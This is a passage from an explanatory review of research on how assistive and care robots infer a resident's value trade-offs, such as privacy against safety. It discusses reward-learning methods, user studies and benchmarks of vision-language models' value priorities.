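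Commands are harder to interpret. Jeon and colleagues use the instruction "Do not go into the water." A robot that never moves obeys it perfectly, but someone who wanted that would have told the robot not to move. So the robot should ask why the person chose these words over others they could have used. The resident said "don't follow me" when she could have said "leave me alone, whatever happens". Her choice is evidence that she would accept help in an emergency, but it is weak evidence because she probably never considered the longer sentence. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that when the options are implicit, the designer may get them wrong, which makes the inference worse.

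The robot combines several kinds of evidence by multiplying their probabilities. It uses a separate β for each kind because a person may be very consistent when she answers a question and much less so when she shoves the robot out of the way. Multiplying is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent once the weights are known. If she switches the camera off every night for a week because her nephew is staying, the robot would count seven pieces of evidence instead of one.

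A robot can learn more from some kinds of behaviour than from others. In the small simulated problems that Jeon and colleagues tried, demonstrations were the most informative at first, when the robot knew almost nothing, and comparisons between two options were better later for fine-tuning. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons can narrow down the weights further than demonstrations or corrections can. The two results are compatible because one demonstration rules out more possible weights than one comparison, even though comparisons rule out more once the robot has a full set of each.

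A demonstration shows only that the person prefers what she did to other things she could have done from the same starting point, whereas a comparison can involve any two courses of events. Someone who has never fallen has never been in the starting position that matters most in the bathroom case, so even years of watching her might leave the robot unsure what she would want there. She can be asked to imagine that position, which is a good argument for Misselhorn's scenarios. However, the proof assumes that her answers reflect the same weights as her behaviour would.

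Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on a larger scale in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*. They trained software on six kinds of feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (scores for whole groups of similar situations), and preferences between descriptions. The ten test problems included simulated walking robots and cars on a motorway. Each kind of feedback could teach the software useful behaviour, and the two based on descriptions generally did best, though in several problems the results stayed well below those achieved with the true reward. A program that knew the true reward supplied all the feedback, with 10,000 items of each kind. No resident will correct her robot that many times, so the results show that the approach can work but give little indication of how quickly.

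### The state of the house

People also leave evidence of their preferences when the robot isn't there. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues note that a home is already arranged the way its occupants like it. They imagine a robot that has to cross a room with a vase in the middle. The robot's owner, Alice, forgot to mention the vase. But she has lived in the room for some time and the vase is still whole, which would be unlikely if she didn't care about breaking it.

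For each possible set of weights, the algorithm considers everything Alice could have done before the robot arrived, and adds up how likely those actions were to leave the room as it is now. It then chooses the weights that make the present state most likely. In small grid worlds, this worked for the vase and for a toy train. It even worked in an orchard where the robot had no instructions. Two apples were already in a basket, so the robot inferred that Alice wanted apples picked, and picked them.

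Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they gave the robot an exact model of its world and wrote the list of features by hand. In one test, the robot found a battery missing and the toy train running. It could not tell whether Alice wanted the train to run or disliked batteries, though it did the right thing in either case.

They also built a case where the method fails. If the vase stands in a corner where Alice would never have walked, the robot can't infer anything about her wishes from the fact that it is unbroken, and drives over it. This happens when the robot knows where Alice started. If it is unsure, it considers routes on which she might have broken the vase. The same problem can arise in the resident's house. An alarm pendant hanging by the shower suggests that she would want help after a fall, and one at the back of a drawer suggests the opposite, or just that she forgot about it.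 But if she has never fallen, the house contains no evidence of how she responds to a fall.

Later work applied the idea mostly to tidying. The robot in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025) learns where a person likes things by combining earlier observations of that person arranging objects with the current state of the room. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) breaks such preferences down into spatial, habitual, semantic and commonsense parts that people can inspect. A person can then see why the robot put the mug by the kettle, which is much harder when the preference is encoded in a neural network.

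Rooms can also mislead a robot, because some of the objects in them may be misplaced. Collin and Ayub (2026), in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, deliberately misplaced some objects in part of their test data, and let the robot leave an object alone if it didn't belong anywhere in the room. A small model learns each user's habits in each room and runs on an ordinary processor. The system calls a large language model only when the small model's prediction is uncertain, which keeps more of the household's data at home. The combined system did better than earlier ones based on language models, while using language models much less.

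But the 30 "users" in their new dataset were characters played by a language model, such as someone who keeps everything within low reach. A real person who does that may have a bad shoulder. A robot would then be wrong to assume she simply likes things low, and wrong again to put everything back up high once it learned that she likes tidy cupboards. Knowing where someone keeps her mugs is also very different from knowing how she ranks privacy and safety, and none of these tidying systems tries to infer one from the other.

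### What counts as serving a value

In the examples so far, the robot already knew how well each option served each value. These scores were given in the camera example and invented for the bathroom door example. In *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) have the software learn the scores too. Its first task, which they call value grounding, is to learn how well different courses of action serve each value. Its second task is to learn how one person ranks the values.

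Their example is a choice between two car journeys. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. For a driver who gives efficiency twice as much weight as sustainability, the totals are −5.6 for the city and −5.4 for the motorway. She takes the motorway because its total is higher, even though it is less efficient and she cares more about efficiency. Without the scores, a robot that observed only this choice could easily infer that she puts sustainability first.

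For the first task, observing good behaviour is not enough. If an expert always chooses action a over b and c, her behaviour shows that a is best but leaves open whether b is better than c. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore use pairs of trajectories, which are sequences of situations and actions. Each pair comes with a number y between 0 and 1 for how much better the first serves a given value:

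y = exp(A₁) / (exp(A₁) + exp(A₂))

A₁ and A₂ are the two trajectories' scores for that value, and 0.5 means they serve it equally well. A neural network adjusts its scores until they reproduce these numbers. The size of the difference matters because the second task trades one value against another, and "better" or "worse" alone would not show how much safety an intrusion adds. If nobody can supply such exact numbers, the researchers suggest having people rate each trajectory on a scale and calculating y from the ratings.

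The second task uses inverse reinforcement learning. The software starts by guessing the person's weights and predicting how often someone with those weights would take each action in each situation. It compares these predictions with how often the person actually takes each action in each situation, adjusts the weights to reduce the difference, and repeats.

The researchers tested both tasks in two simulations. In the first, a firefighter in a burning tower block weighs professionalism (good and safe practice) against proximity (saving people no matter what). The software learned scores from 10,000 comparisons, and these scores ranked random pairs of trajectories correctly more than 98% of the time. It then recovered the weights that six simulated firefighters gave the two values, with errors of at most about 0.002.

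In the second simulation, drivers on part of Shanghai's road network weigh sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The software learned the scores almost perfectly from 7,000 comparisons, and every simulated driver's routes matched the predicted ones. But some of the weights it estimated were badly wrong. One driver's true weights were 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, while the software estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Roads that save time also tend to save fuel, so quite different weights lead to the same routes. The estimate still predicted that driver's preference between random pairs of trajectories 95% of the time.

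For the resident, privacy and dignity are probably as hard to separate as time and fuel, because almost anything that keeps people out of the bathroom protects both. A robot could predict her wishes there very well without knowing which of the two she cares about, then get them wrong when protecting one no longer protects the other. If she needs help washing, for example, she might accept a human carer to preserve her dignity but prefer a machine for privacy.

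The simulations also made the method's task easier. The firefighters and drivers chose by a weighted sum, exactly as the software assumed, and for the second task the researchers gave the software each one's full pattern of behaviour instead of a limited sample. The researchers also acknowledge that their method assumes everyone agrees on what serves each value, the weights stay the same in every context, and other motives count only as tie-breakers. The assumption that everyone agrees is the most doubtful in a home. In the survey question about a guest's allergy, for instance, software that assumed everyone agreed on the danger would attribute the whole gap between the countries to values.

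The same research group's *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) uses real choices from 388 people in Switzerland, each of whom chose nine times between two train routes. The software learned the values' meanings perfectly, but from comparisons that the researchers had calculated with their own definitions, so this result doesn't show whether the travellers shared those definitions. Because each person made only nine choices, the software sorted the travellers into at most three groups and estimated weights for each group.

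*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the grouping to longer sequences of actions, again in simulation. A care robot could start a new resident with the weights of the group she resembles, then adjust them as it learns her preferences.

Qin, Ban and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Human-Aware Robot Policies for Adaptive Assistance*, simulate robots that feed people, give them drinks and wash them in bed. The simulated users give different weights to avoiding spilt food, accidental contact and too much force. The robot isn't told these weights and doesn't ask about them. One part of its software predicts how the person will move, and another estimates the weights from the robot's interactions with the person.

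For feeding, the users' average reward rose from 109 with standard software to 119. Nearly all of the gain came from predicting movement, since the reward was already 118 without the estimated weights. But the weights did change the robot's behavior, with the penalty for excessive force falling from 4.6 to 0.3 and the penalty for spills from 2.9 to 0.7. For washing, the robot completed the task 60% of the time, against 15% with the standard software. Qin and colleagues describe the estimate as made "on the fly", but for feeding it developed during a training run of about 12 hours in which the simulated user was also learning, so the result doesn't show that the robot could adjust to a new resident during a single meal.

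### Using language to find the right features

All of these methods can only weigh features on the robot's list. Suppose the resident keeps pushing the robot out of her bedroom at night. If the list contains only privacy and safety, the robot will conclude that she values privacy, when the real reason may be that its fan keeps her awake. Observing her on more evenings won't correct the mistake, because each push makes the robot more certain of the wrong conclusion.

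A single sentence from the person might help the robot work out which trade-off she prefers. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), people correct the robot in words to specify which features matter, and their demonstrations set the weights. This makes sense because "I can hear it humming" is enough to show that noise matters, but it is hard to put into words exactly how much safety she would trade for less noise. *Masked IRL* (2025) also combines language with demonstrations. It pairs each demonstration with a spoken preference and uses a language model to help decide which of the possible explanations is right. Both methods still use the linear weights and the noisy choice model, or close variants of them, so the language model supplements inverse reinforcement learning here.

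In other systems, the model works more directly from behaviour. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) gives an agent a few unlabelled demonstrations, as video or as lists of actions, and then an ambiguous instruction such as "Prepare an apple". The agent has to infer the most likely preference and act on it. Each demonstration shows several habits, and the instruction determines which one is relevant. The bathroom case is similar, because a month of the resident's habits would include plenty about lunch but very little about falls.

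In *Multimodal Large Language Models for Real-Time Situated Reasoning* (2026), a robot vacuum cleaner sends pictures of a living room to GPT-4o, which decides whether to start cleaning. Overall, the model identified what people were doing and balanced cleanliness against respect for them, even though the camera was close to the floor and its view was often blocked. Recognising that someone is on the phone helps with the scores, because it shows how much the noise would disturb her. It doesn't show how much she minds a dirty carpet, so a model that hasn't learned this from her has to rely on an assumption about what people usually want.

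A robot can also check its conclusions with the person. The robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) infers weights from a few demonstrations and identifies the features it has seen too little of. It then explains in plain words what it has concluded, so that the person can see the gap and give more demonstrations to fill it. In the resident's home, it might explain that it has learned to keep its camera off in the evening but hasn't learned what she would want after a fall. She could tell it, since a fall would be impractical to demonstrate.

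## How well do these predictions hold when tested with people?

Many of the results come from simulated users programmed to choose by a weighted sum. Real people get bored, change their minds and go along with advice they only half agree with. In an ideal test, a robot would watch a resident in ordinary situations and predict what she would want in a conflict it had never seen her face, and researchers would then find out whether she agreed. Researchers have tested parts of this separately, mostly with students and online volunteers.

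### A search mission with two values

*Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested a robot that inferred people's priorities while working with them. In a video game, the participant moves a soldier through a town and searches 40 sites for gunmen. Before each site, a drone reports how likely a threat is, and a robot adviser recommends either going straight in or sending an armoured robot first. The armoured robot takes about 15 seconds to deploy, but without it the soldier loses 5 points of health if a gunman is inside. Each choice trades health against time, and the adviser estimates what share of weight the participant gives to health, with the rest going to time.

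The adviser uses Bayes' rule and the noisy choice model, but it also allows for trust. If t is the participant's trust in the adviser, from 0 to 1, and q is the probability that she would pick the recommended action on her own, then

P(she follows the recommendation) = t + (1 − t) · q

A person who follows a recommendation either goes along out of trust or decides for herself and happens to agree. Her level of trust affects how much the adviser can learn from her. Suppose q, the probability that she agrees when she decides for herself, is 0.9 for someone who puts health first and 0.1 for someone who puts time first. If trust is 0.2, the first person is 3.3 times as likely as the second to follow the recommendation (0.92 against 0.28). If trust is 0.8, the first person is only 1.2 times as likely to follow it (0.98 against 0.82). But the second person is nine times as likely as the first to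 refuse at either level of trust. Under this model, when a resident accepts nearly everything her robot suggests, each acceptance gives it little evidence about her values, and each of her rare refusals gives it much more.

Each participant played three missions, each with a different adviser. The fixed adviser assumed that she shared its weights. The second learned her weights and used them to predict her behaviour, but still based its recommendations on its own weights. The adaptive adviser learned her weights and adopted them.

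All the participants were University of Michigan students, with an average age of about 22. In the first experiment, with 30 people, the advisers that learned started from an informed prior, which the researchers had calculated from earlier players of the same game. In the second, with 24 people, these advisers started from a uniform prior, in which every weight was equally likely.

| Measure | Prior | Fixed adviser | Learns, keeps its own weights | Adaptive adviser |
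|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 1) | Informed | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Average trust (0 to 1) | Uniform | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | Informed | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | Uniform | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Intention to rely on it (1 to 7) | Informed | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Intention to rely on it (1 to 7) | Uniform | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
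| Team performance | Informed | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| Team performance | Uniform | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

With the uniform prior, people trusted the adaptive adviser much more, followed it more often and felt less frustrated. With the informed prior, the only significant difference was that people were less willing to rely on the adaptive adviser than on the fixed one. Team performance, which combines the health and time left at the end according to the participant's stated priorities, did not differ significantly in either experiment.

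### Why good population data can be enough

The two results are consistent because the advisers in the first experiment already gave advice close to what the participants wanted. The earlier players came from the same student population, and most people in this game would rather save health than time, so the adaptive adviser had little to correct.

*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) reports the second experiment again, with the same 24 people, and adds simulations that help explain it. In the simulations, a person loses 10 points of health by meeting a gunman unprotected and 10 points of time by using the armoured robot. An adviser that weighs health and time equally counts using the armoured robot as a loss of 5, and going in unprotected as a loss of 5 times the chance of a gunman. The second loss can never be more than 5, so the adviser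 has no reason to recommend the armoured robot at any site. Someone who gives health a weight of 0.7 would want the armoured robot whenever the chance of a gunman is above 43%. The fixed adviser in the second experiment probably had a similar fault.

The adaptive adviser that started with no information did almost as well as the advisers that started with good data. Trust averaged 0.65 against about 0.72, and people followed nearly the same number of recommendations, though this compares two different groups of people. A care robot with good data on people like its user may therefore gain little, on average, from learning about her in particular. (It might still gain something, since an experiment with 30 people can easily miss a modest benefit.)

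But the data would have to be very good. The students had similar priorities, while in Li and colleagues' survey people within one country disagreed widely about the bathroom door. Bhat, Shi and colleagues expect personal learning to matter more when users are more diverse.

They suggest that people were less willing to rely on the adaptive adviser in the first experiment because its small adjustments made it less predictable. This guess is plausible, since a resident might well prefer a robot that always waits 20 minutes outside the bathroom to one whose limit moves between 17 and 24 minutes as it learns.

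Higher trust also doesn't prove that the estimates were accurate. Participants used a slider before each mission to rank health and time, but the researchers do not report how closely the inferred weights matched those settings. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues think performance stayed the same because participants had enough information to decide well without the adviser. Participants made similar choices in every mission, and the adaptive adviser agreed with them more often. A robot outside a bathroom door, however, has to act with no one there to overrule a bad recommendation.

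Two simulation results are worrying for a care robot. Mismatched values reduced trust in the adviser only when the town was dangerous. Most bathroom visits are safe, so a resident could trust a robot with the wrong weights for years and discover the mismatch only when she falls. Trust was also low when the adviser and the simulated person were both extremely cautious, because the person judged each recommendation by its outcome, and many precautions proved unnecessary. A resident who wants the robot to check on her after 15 minutes may still lose patience after it interrupts a dozen harmless visits. Both results depend on an assumed formula for trust, and the experiment with people covered only a high-risk town, with gunmen at 23 of the 40 sites.

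The mission contains a real trade-off, but not one that involves privacy or dignity. The health at stake is a game character's, and the person always makes the final decision.

### Choosing between two instructions

Kayal, Brinkman and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Supportive Technology Based on User Values*, come closer to the bathroom case because the values they studied included both privacy and safety. However, they studied a phone app that shares locations within a family, not a robot.

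In one example, a father asks an app to tell him when his eight-year-old daughter reaches the park, but not to send him her location between three and five, when he has a meeting. If she gets to the park at four, the app has to break one of these commitments. A robot faces the same kind of conflict if a resident tells it to come and find her whenever she has been quiet for too long, later tells it not to follow her into the bathroom, and is then quiet for too long in the bathroom.

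The 396 participants, recruited online from English-speaking countries, each played a parent or an eight-year-old child. They divided a pie chart among friendship, privacy, safety, independence and responsibility to show how much each mattered to their character. They then wrote requests for the app and filled in another chart for each to show which values it served. When two requests clashed, they moved a slider towards the one they would rather keep. About a third of the planned conflicts never arose because participants had not written the requests the researchers expected, which left 1,067 to analyse.

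The model favours the commitment whose chart is closer to the person's own. For each value, it calculates

|second commitment − own chart| − |first commitment − own chart|

where a positive number favours the first commitment. Suppose safety takes up 0.3 of a person's own chart, 0.2 of the first commitment's and 0.5 of the second's. The result is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so on safety the model favours the first commitment, even though safety is a bigger part of what the second one does. A weighted sum would favour the second on that value. The study therefore tests whether knowing people's values helps to predict their choices, but not whether people choose by a weighted sum.

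Kayal and colleagues compared this with two simpler clues, recency and norm type (whether a commitment requires or forbids sharing). Participants preferred the newer commitment 65.5% of the time and the one that required sharing 62.9% of the time.

| Information in the model | Conflicts predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Recency | 68.4% |
| Recency and values | 75.1% |
| Recency and norm type | 77.6% |
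| Recency, norm type and values | 77.9% |

Adding values clearly improves a model that otherwise uses only recency. When the model also includes the norm type, values add 0.3 percentage points, or about three more correct predictions in 1,067. That improvement is statistically significant but hardly useful. Requests to share a location probably serve safety more often than requests not to share it, so the norm type may already contain most of the information in the charts. The researchers also appear to have calculated these percentages on the same answers they used to fit the models, so predictions for new people could be worse.

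The simple clues would not settle the resident's case, because they conflict. Recency favours her April order to stay out, while norm type favours her March request because it requires the robot to do something. The preference for newer commitments may also be partly an artefact of the study design, since the newer one always appeared on the right-hand side of the slider.

More encouragingly, a robot might be able to use other people's scores for how well an action serves each value and learn only the weights from its user. The model with recency and values did slightly better when the researchers replaced each person's own charts for the commitments with the average of everyone's (74.4% against 72.3%; using both gave the 75.1% in the table). This result gives some support to Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' assumption that people agree on what serves each value, at least for sharing locations.

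The findings on privacy are less encouraging. The match between a commitment and a person's privacy weight did not significantly predict her choice in any model. When participants filled in the general chart again at the end, their answers were least consistent for privacy, with a reliability of 0.52 compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for the other values. The participants were adults imagining a character's priorities, and people may be surer of their own. Still, if a person's answer about privacy can shift within one session, a robot shouldn't rely on asking her once on the day it arrives.

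### Learning from exercise sessions

Kayal and colleagues asked people for their values and suggested that later studies could infer them from behaviour. In *Preference Learning in Assistive Robotics*, Woodworth, Ferrari and colleagues (2018) inferred preferences from behaviour with a real robot, but with only four participants, aged 20 to 24. The participants did exercises to prevent strain injuries in about two ten-minute sessions a day, Monday to Friday for one week.

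The robot, a screen on a wheeled stand, offered 16 exercises: eight parts of the body, each with a standing and a non-standing version. At the start of each session it showed advice from a physical therapist, which participants were free to ignore. The method tries to separate what a person generally likes from what she does because of the advice:

ωᵢ = θ + kᵢ · Rᵢ

Here ωᵢ is the set of weights that explains her choices under advice i, θ is her lasting preferences, Rᵢ is the set of exercises that the advice rewards, and kᵢ is how much the advice influences her. The robot knows Rᵢ and has to estimate θ and kᵢ. It looks for small weights that make her actual choices score higher than the alternatives, with a wider margin for alternatives that differ more from what she did. The robot uses this method instead of Bayes' rule, and the method allows for some mistakes.

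This separation would be useful in a home. One resident might leave the bathroom door ajar because she likes to know somebody can hear her, and another only because her doctor told her to. A robot that couldn't tell these reasons apart would underestimate how much the second resident cares about privacy.

The robot got better at predicting how long the next session would last as it saw more sessions, though each extra session helped less. It also inferred that one participant liked to stand and preferred exercises for the back. But Woodworth and colleagues had no independent record of what the participants preferred. Their more general test compared the robot's predictions with a random choice of exercises, so it's unclear whether the method predicts better than assuming that people will do what they usually do.

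The researchers hope that a robot could use such knowledge in other activities. For example, a robot that noticed someone had trouble bending during exercises could fetch things from low cupboards when she cooks. But the participants only did exercises, so the study didn't test even this step, which is smaller than the one from a camera switch to a bathroom door.

### Habits at the table

In the Carnegie Mellon University thesis *Assistive value alignment using in-situ naturalistic human behaviors*, Newman (2024) argues that robots should learn from what people naturally do during a task, because people's earlier answers to abstract questions may not match what they want during the task.

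Newman recorded where 24 people looked and how they moved a joystick as they steered a robot arm to pick up food. Software was then used to recognise patterns in this behaviour, such as looking around before moving the arm. At best, it labelled about 70% correctly. When Newman trained the software on all but one participant and tested it on that person, repeating this for each participant, accuracy averaged about 60% and ranged from 46% to 70%. Differences between people can therefore affect accuracy even before a robot tries to infer what anyone values.

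In a second study, 199 people each set five dinner tables on a screen, choosing from 125 plates, cups and pieces of cutlery. An AI model saw four of each person's tables and predicted the fifth. The table below shows how often predictions put items close to where the person had put them, by a strict and a looser standard.

| Source of the prediction | Strict match | Looser match |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of one of the person's own earlier tables | 58.6% | 74.5% |
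| Best version of the AI model | 48.3% | 66.6% |
| Another human who saw the same four tables | 43.2% | 66.9% |
| Table set by the most similar other participant | 5.2% | 18.2% |

The AI model did about as well as a human with the same evidence, but copying an earlier table arrangement beat both. When a situation repeats, what the person did last time is a hard prediction to beat. However, the copying method had perfect information about where everything had been, which a robot's camera might not supply. Inferred weights become useful when there is no earlier choice to copy, as in the first bathroom emergency.

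Predicting a person's preferences from those of a similar stranger worked very badly here, although population data worked well in the search mission of Bhat, Shi and colleagues. This is probably because most participants in that mission wanted to protect the soldier, while people disagree widely about where a fork goes. A robot gains more from learning about its own user when people differ more.

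Newman also developed a way for robots to learn from people's corrections while they work together, but tested it only on simulated users. Newman warns that learning from behaviour has its own bias. Someone who rides a motorcycle without a helmet may sincerely want to stay safe, but a robot that only watches her would infer that she doesn't care much about safety. Similarly, a resident who refuses the robot's arm on the stairs may badly want to stay out of hospital. Newman suggests combining observation with interviews, and leaves conflicts between such goals to future work.

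### Reactions to a robot that intrudes

In *Evaluating human perception of value-laden decisions made by a humanoid robot* (Ciupinska, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2025), the robot iCub described 30 household scenarios aloud, and participants judged what it did in them. Its actions violated privacy, freedom or social norms to different degrees. People tolerated violations of freedom most, then privacy, then social norms. The pattern was the same when a human took the robot's place.

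This study's subject is the closest to the bathroom case, but its ranking of the values depends on the scenarios it used. A slight restriction of freedom is easier to accept than a gross breach of manners. Similarly, the size of a value weight depends on how someone has defined one point of privacy. The ranking is also hard to apply to a robot that walks in on a resident who has told it to stay out, because that violates all three values at once.

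The researchers also wanted to measure how much values matter to people without asking them directly. Participants took longer to respond when the violation was more severe, which the researchers interpret as a sign of greater mental effort. A robot could easily measure hesitation without asking the resident to fill in anything. But a slow answer could also mean that she finds two options almost equally good. Someone with a firm rule against cameras in the bathroom would presumably refuse at once, and a robot that took speed for indifference would misjudge her. The link between severity and response time is a pattern across scenarios. To use it, a robot would also have to know that one person's hesitation reflects how much each value matters to her.

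Participants in *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (2025) could distinguish a robot that showed awareness of human values from one that did not. But a robot can seem considerate and still be wrong about what a particular person wants. Zhao (2026), in *Integrating Learning and Collaboration for Human-Robot Alignment*, found that a robot's uncertainty only partly matches people's judgement of when they need to step in. So a robot that asks for help only when its estimate is uncertain will sometimes carry on when its user thinks she should intervene.

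### What a home trial would have to test

None of these studies measured dignity as a value or spent months following a robot that infers trade-offs over privacy or dignity in people's homes. The participants in the search mission and the exercise study were mostly in their early twenties, and those in the location-sharing study were 31 on average, so the results provide little evidence about frail older people who need help to wash.

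People may feel differently about a robot once they live with it. *Privacy*, part of the HRI Value Compass, an online guide to values in human-robot interaction, points out that sharing a home with a robot around the clock is very different from meeting one occasionally. People may need guaranteed time without the robot, even if they can switch it off. A robot's estimate of how much someone values privacy, learned in the first week while the robot is still a novelty, could be badly out of date by the sixth month.

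A home trial would also include few emergencies. If each resident had one in the bathroom every two years, a six-month trial with 40 residents would include about ten. Almost all of the robot's predictions would be about harmless bathroom visits, and it could get those right without knowing what anyone would want after a fall. Researchers could get more evidence from milder conflicts, such as a missed meal or a bedroom door that stays closed all morning. They could record the robot's prediction, then ask the resident that evening what she would have wanted, though by then she would know how things had turned out.

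They would also need to compare the robot with two simpler ones. One could use the average weights of similar residents, which worked well for the students in the search mission. The other could repeat the resident's last choice, which worked best for the dinner tables. If a robot that infers her values can't predict her wishes better than these two, there is little reason for it to watch her so closely.

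## What do a robot's AI models put first before they know the person?

The methods described so far learn one person's value weights and then calculate which action suits that person. In many newer robots, a vision-language model (an AI model that takes images and text as input) chooses the next action instead. The robot sends the model a camera image, a description of the task and sometimes a list of possible actions. The model returns an action, such as "knock on the bathroom door", and the robot's other software carries it out.

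Training makes such a model more likely to choose some kinds of action than others, even though nobody has given it a set of value weights. When a robot arrives in a new home, these tendencies are in effect its first guess about the resident, like the prior in the camera example. But they can be harder to correct than a prior. Under Bayes' rule, enough evidence will outweigh any prior that doesn't rule out the truth, whereas a language model may keep choosing the same way after somebody tells it what the resident wants.

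### A test with thousands of household dilemmas

*RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) measured these leanings with 8,707 pictures of homes and 59,612 possible robot actions. In one scene, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman is crouching against the wall, crying. The robot could mop the floor before somebody slips, or it could try to comfort her.

None of the homes are real, because collecting pictures of real ones would raise privacy problems of its own. AI models produced nearly everything in four steps:

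1. The researchers drew a person from the World Values Survey, which covers 64 countries in this edition, and added a room and a time of day. A language model wrote a scenario around them in which a robot has to make a choice.
2. A model proposed 17 actions for each scenario, each meant to favour a different value. The 17 values combine Abbo and colleagues' eight with Li and colleagues' ten norms, counting privacy once.
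3. A model wrote how each person affected would react to each action. From these reactions it extracted the value that the action puts first, such as "gentle deference to support elderly independence". Another model sorted these labels into Li and colleagues' ten norms.
4. An image model drew the scene from the robot's point of view.

A language model filtered the results at each stage, and one of the researchers then spent about 30 hours removing faulty images. Just over half of the original 16,000 scenarios remained. The model's judgements matched human ones well on most individual criteria, but less well on whether to accept a scenario overall (an F1 score of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement).

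The instructions for writing scenarios limited them to low to moderate dangers and to conflicts that a viewer could understand from a single picture. These limits would probably have excluded the resident's closed bathroom door. The results therefore apply to everyday trade-offs, not to possible emergencies that the robot can't see.

### From choices to a ranking

Han and colleagues showed ten models each picture with some background and the list of actions, and asked for the most appropriate one. They repeated every question five times with the actions in a different order. To turn the answers into a ranking they used Bradley-Terry scores, a method from the 1950s for ranking things by comparing them in pairs. Each kind of value gets a strength v, and the probability that a model chooses an action of kind i over one of kind j is

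P(i over j) = vᵢ / (vᵢ + vⱼ)

If safety has strength 3 and privacy has strength 1, the model picks the safety action three times out of four. Replacing each strength v with exp(β · U) gives the earlier noisy choice model for two options.

Suppose the robot in the hallway could also leave the woman alone to give her privacy, and the model chooses to mop. That counts as one win for safety over consideration and one over privacy. Software finds a strength for each value that together best fit all the wins and losses. The published score is the logarithm of a value's strength minus the average logarithm for all the values, so zero is average.

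Safety and accommodation (fitting in with what people are doing) scored high in model after model. Privacy and security (here, protecting sensitive information) scored low. The mix of labels in the dataset can't explain this by itself. Although 27% of the actions have a safety label and only 8% have a privacy label, a model that chose at random would give every value about the same score.

The ranking could still partly reflect the quality of the actions. If the privacy actions tended to be weak, such as leaving a wet floor wet, a sensible person might avoid them too. The benchmark contains no choices by real residents, so it can't show whether the models undervalue privacy compared with the people they would serve. The ranking may also depend on which options the models are given. An earlier version of *RobotValues* paired each picture with only two actions, and its summary listed compliance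 and conformity, not privacy, as low-scoring values.

### Telling the model what to put first

A model's leaning towards safety would matter less if a robot could correct it by telling the model that this resident puts privacy first. Han and colleagues tested this by naming a value in the prompt and counting how often each model chose an action labelled with that value.

When the requested value matched the model's default choice in that scene, the models complied in 65% to 80% of cases, compared with about 35% for random choice. When the two conflicted, they complied in only 13% to 25% of cases, and six of the ten models did slightly worse than the roughly 20% expected by chance. The chance rate is higher for matching cases because several actions in a scene can share a common label such as safety. The instruction must still have changed some choices, since a model that stuck to its default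 would have failed nearly every conflicting case.

Misunderstanding which action served which value doesn't fully explain the low compliance. The researchers asked the models about this separately, and in the conflicting cases where a model identified the value correctly, compliance was still only 16% to 29%. Replacing broad labels like "privacy" with more specific ones, like the one about elderly independence, helped somewhat, with compliance in conflicting cases at 16% to 31%.

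Training made a much bigger difference. After the researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-2B, on part of the dataset, its compliance in conflicting cases rose from 18% to 78%. The test scenes were new to the model but came from the same process as the training scenes, so it may have learned the labelling patterns of the models that generated the scenes. On a separate test of choosing text responses that express a given value, its accuracy rose only from 48% to 54%.

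A robot can infer its user's values well and still fail to serve them if its model rarely acts on what it infers. Suppose the robot correctly infers 90% of the time that a resident would put privacy first, but its model acts on that inference in only 20% of the cases where it conflicts with the model's default priority. Leaving aside lucky mistakes, the resident gets what she wants in 18% of those cases. Perfect inference would raise this to only 20%, while a model that complied 78% of the time would raise it to about 70% with the same inference.

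Designers could also take the final choice away from the model. The model would suggest actions and score each one on each value, and ordinary software would use the resident's weights to choose among them. The model's biases could still affect the scores, but people could at least inspect the scores.

### Do larger models do better?

The ten models were small ones that robotics researchers use, with up to about eight billion parameters. Han and colleagues left out general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and dropped Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 because of its cost and rate limits. Other researchers have tested larger models on related problems, but not on this benchmark.

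*EgoNormia* (2025), an early study, tested models on 1,853 questions about the right thing to do in first-person videos, including questions about privacy and safety. The best model scored 54%, while people scored 92%.

In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro as planners in 550 simulated scenes. Each scene has an everyday goal that the planner can reach politely or rudely. In one group of scenes, a friend asks for help finding his ball, which is in somebody else's bedroom with the door open. The table gives averages for the three models.

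| What the model was told | Followed the norm, all scenes | Respected the private bedroom | Respected it and did the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the goal | 24.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| The goal and a broad reminder | 43.9% | 16.7% | 6.0% |
| The goal and the exact rule | 63.8% | 71.3% | 47.3% |

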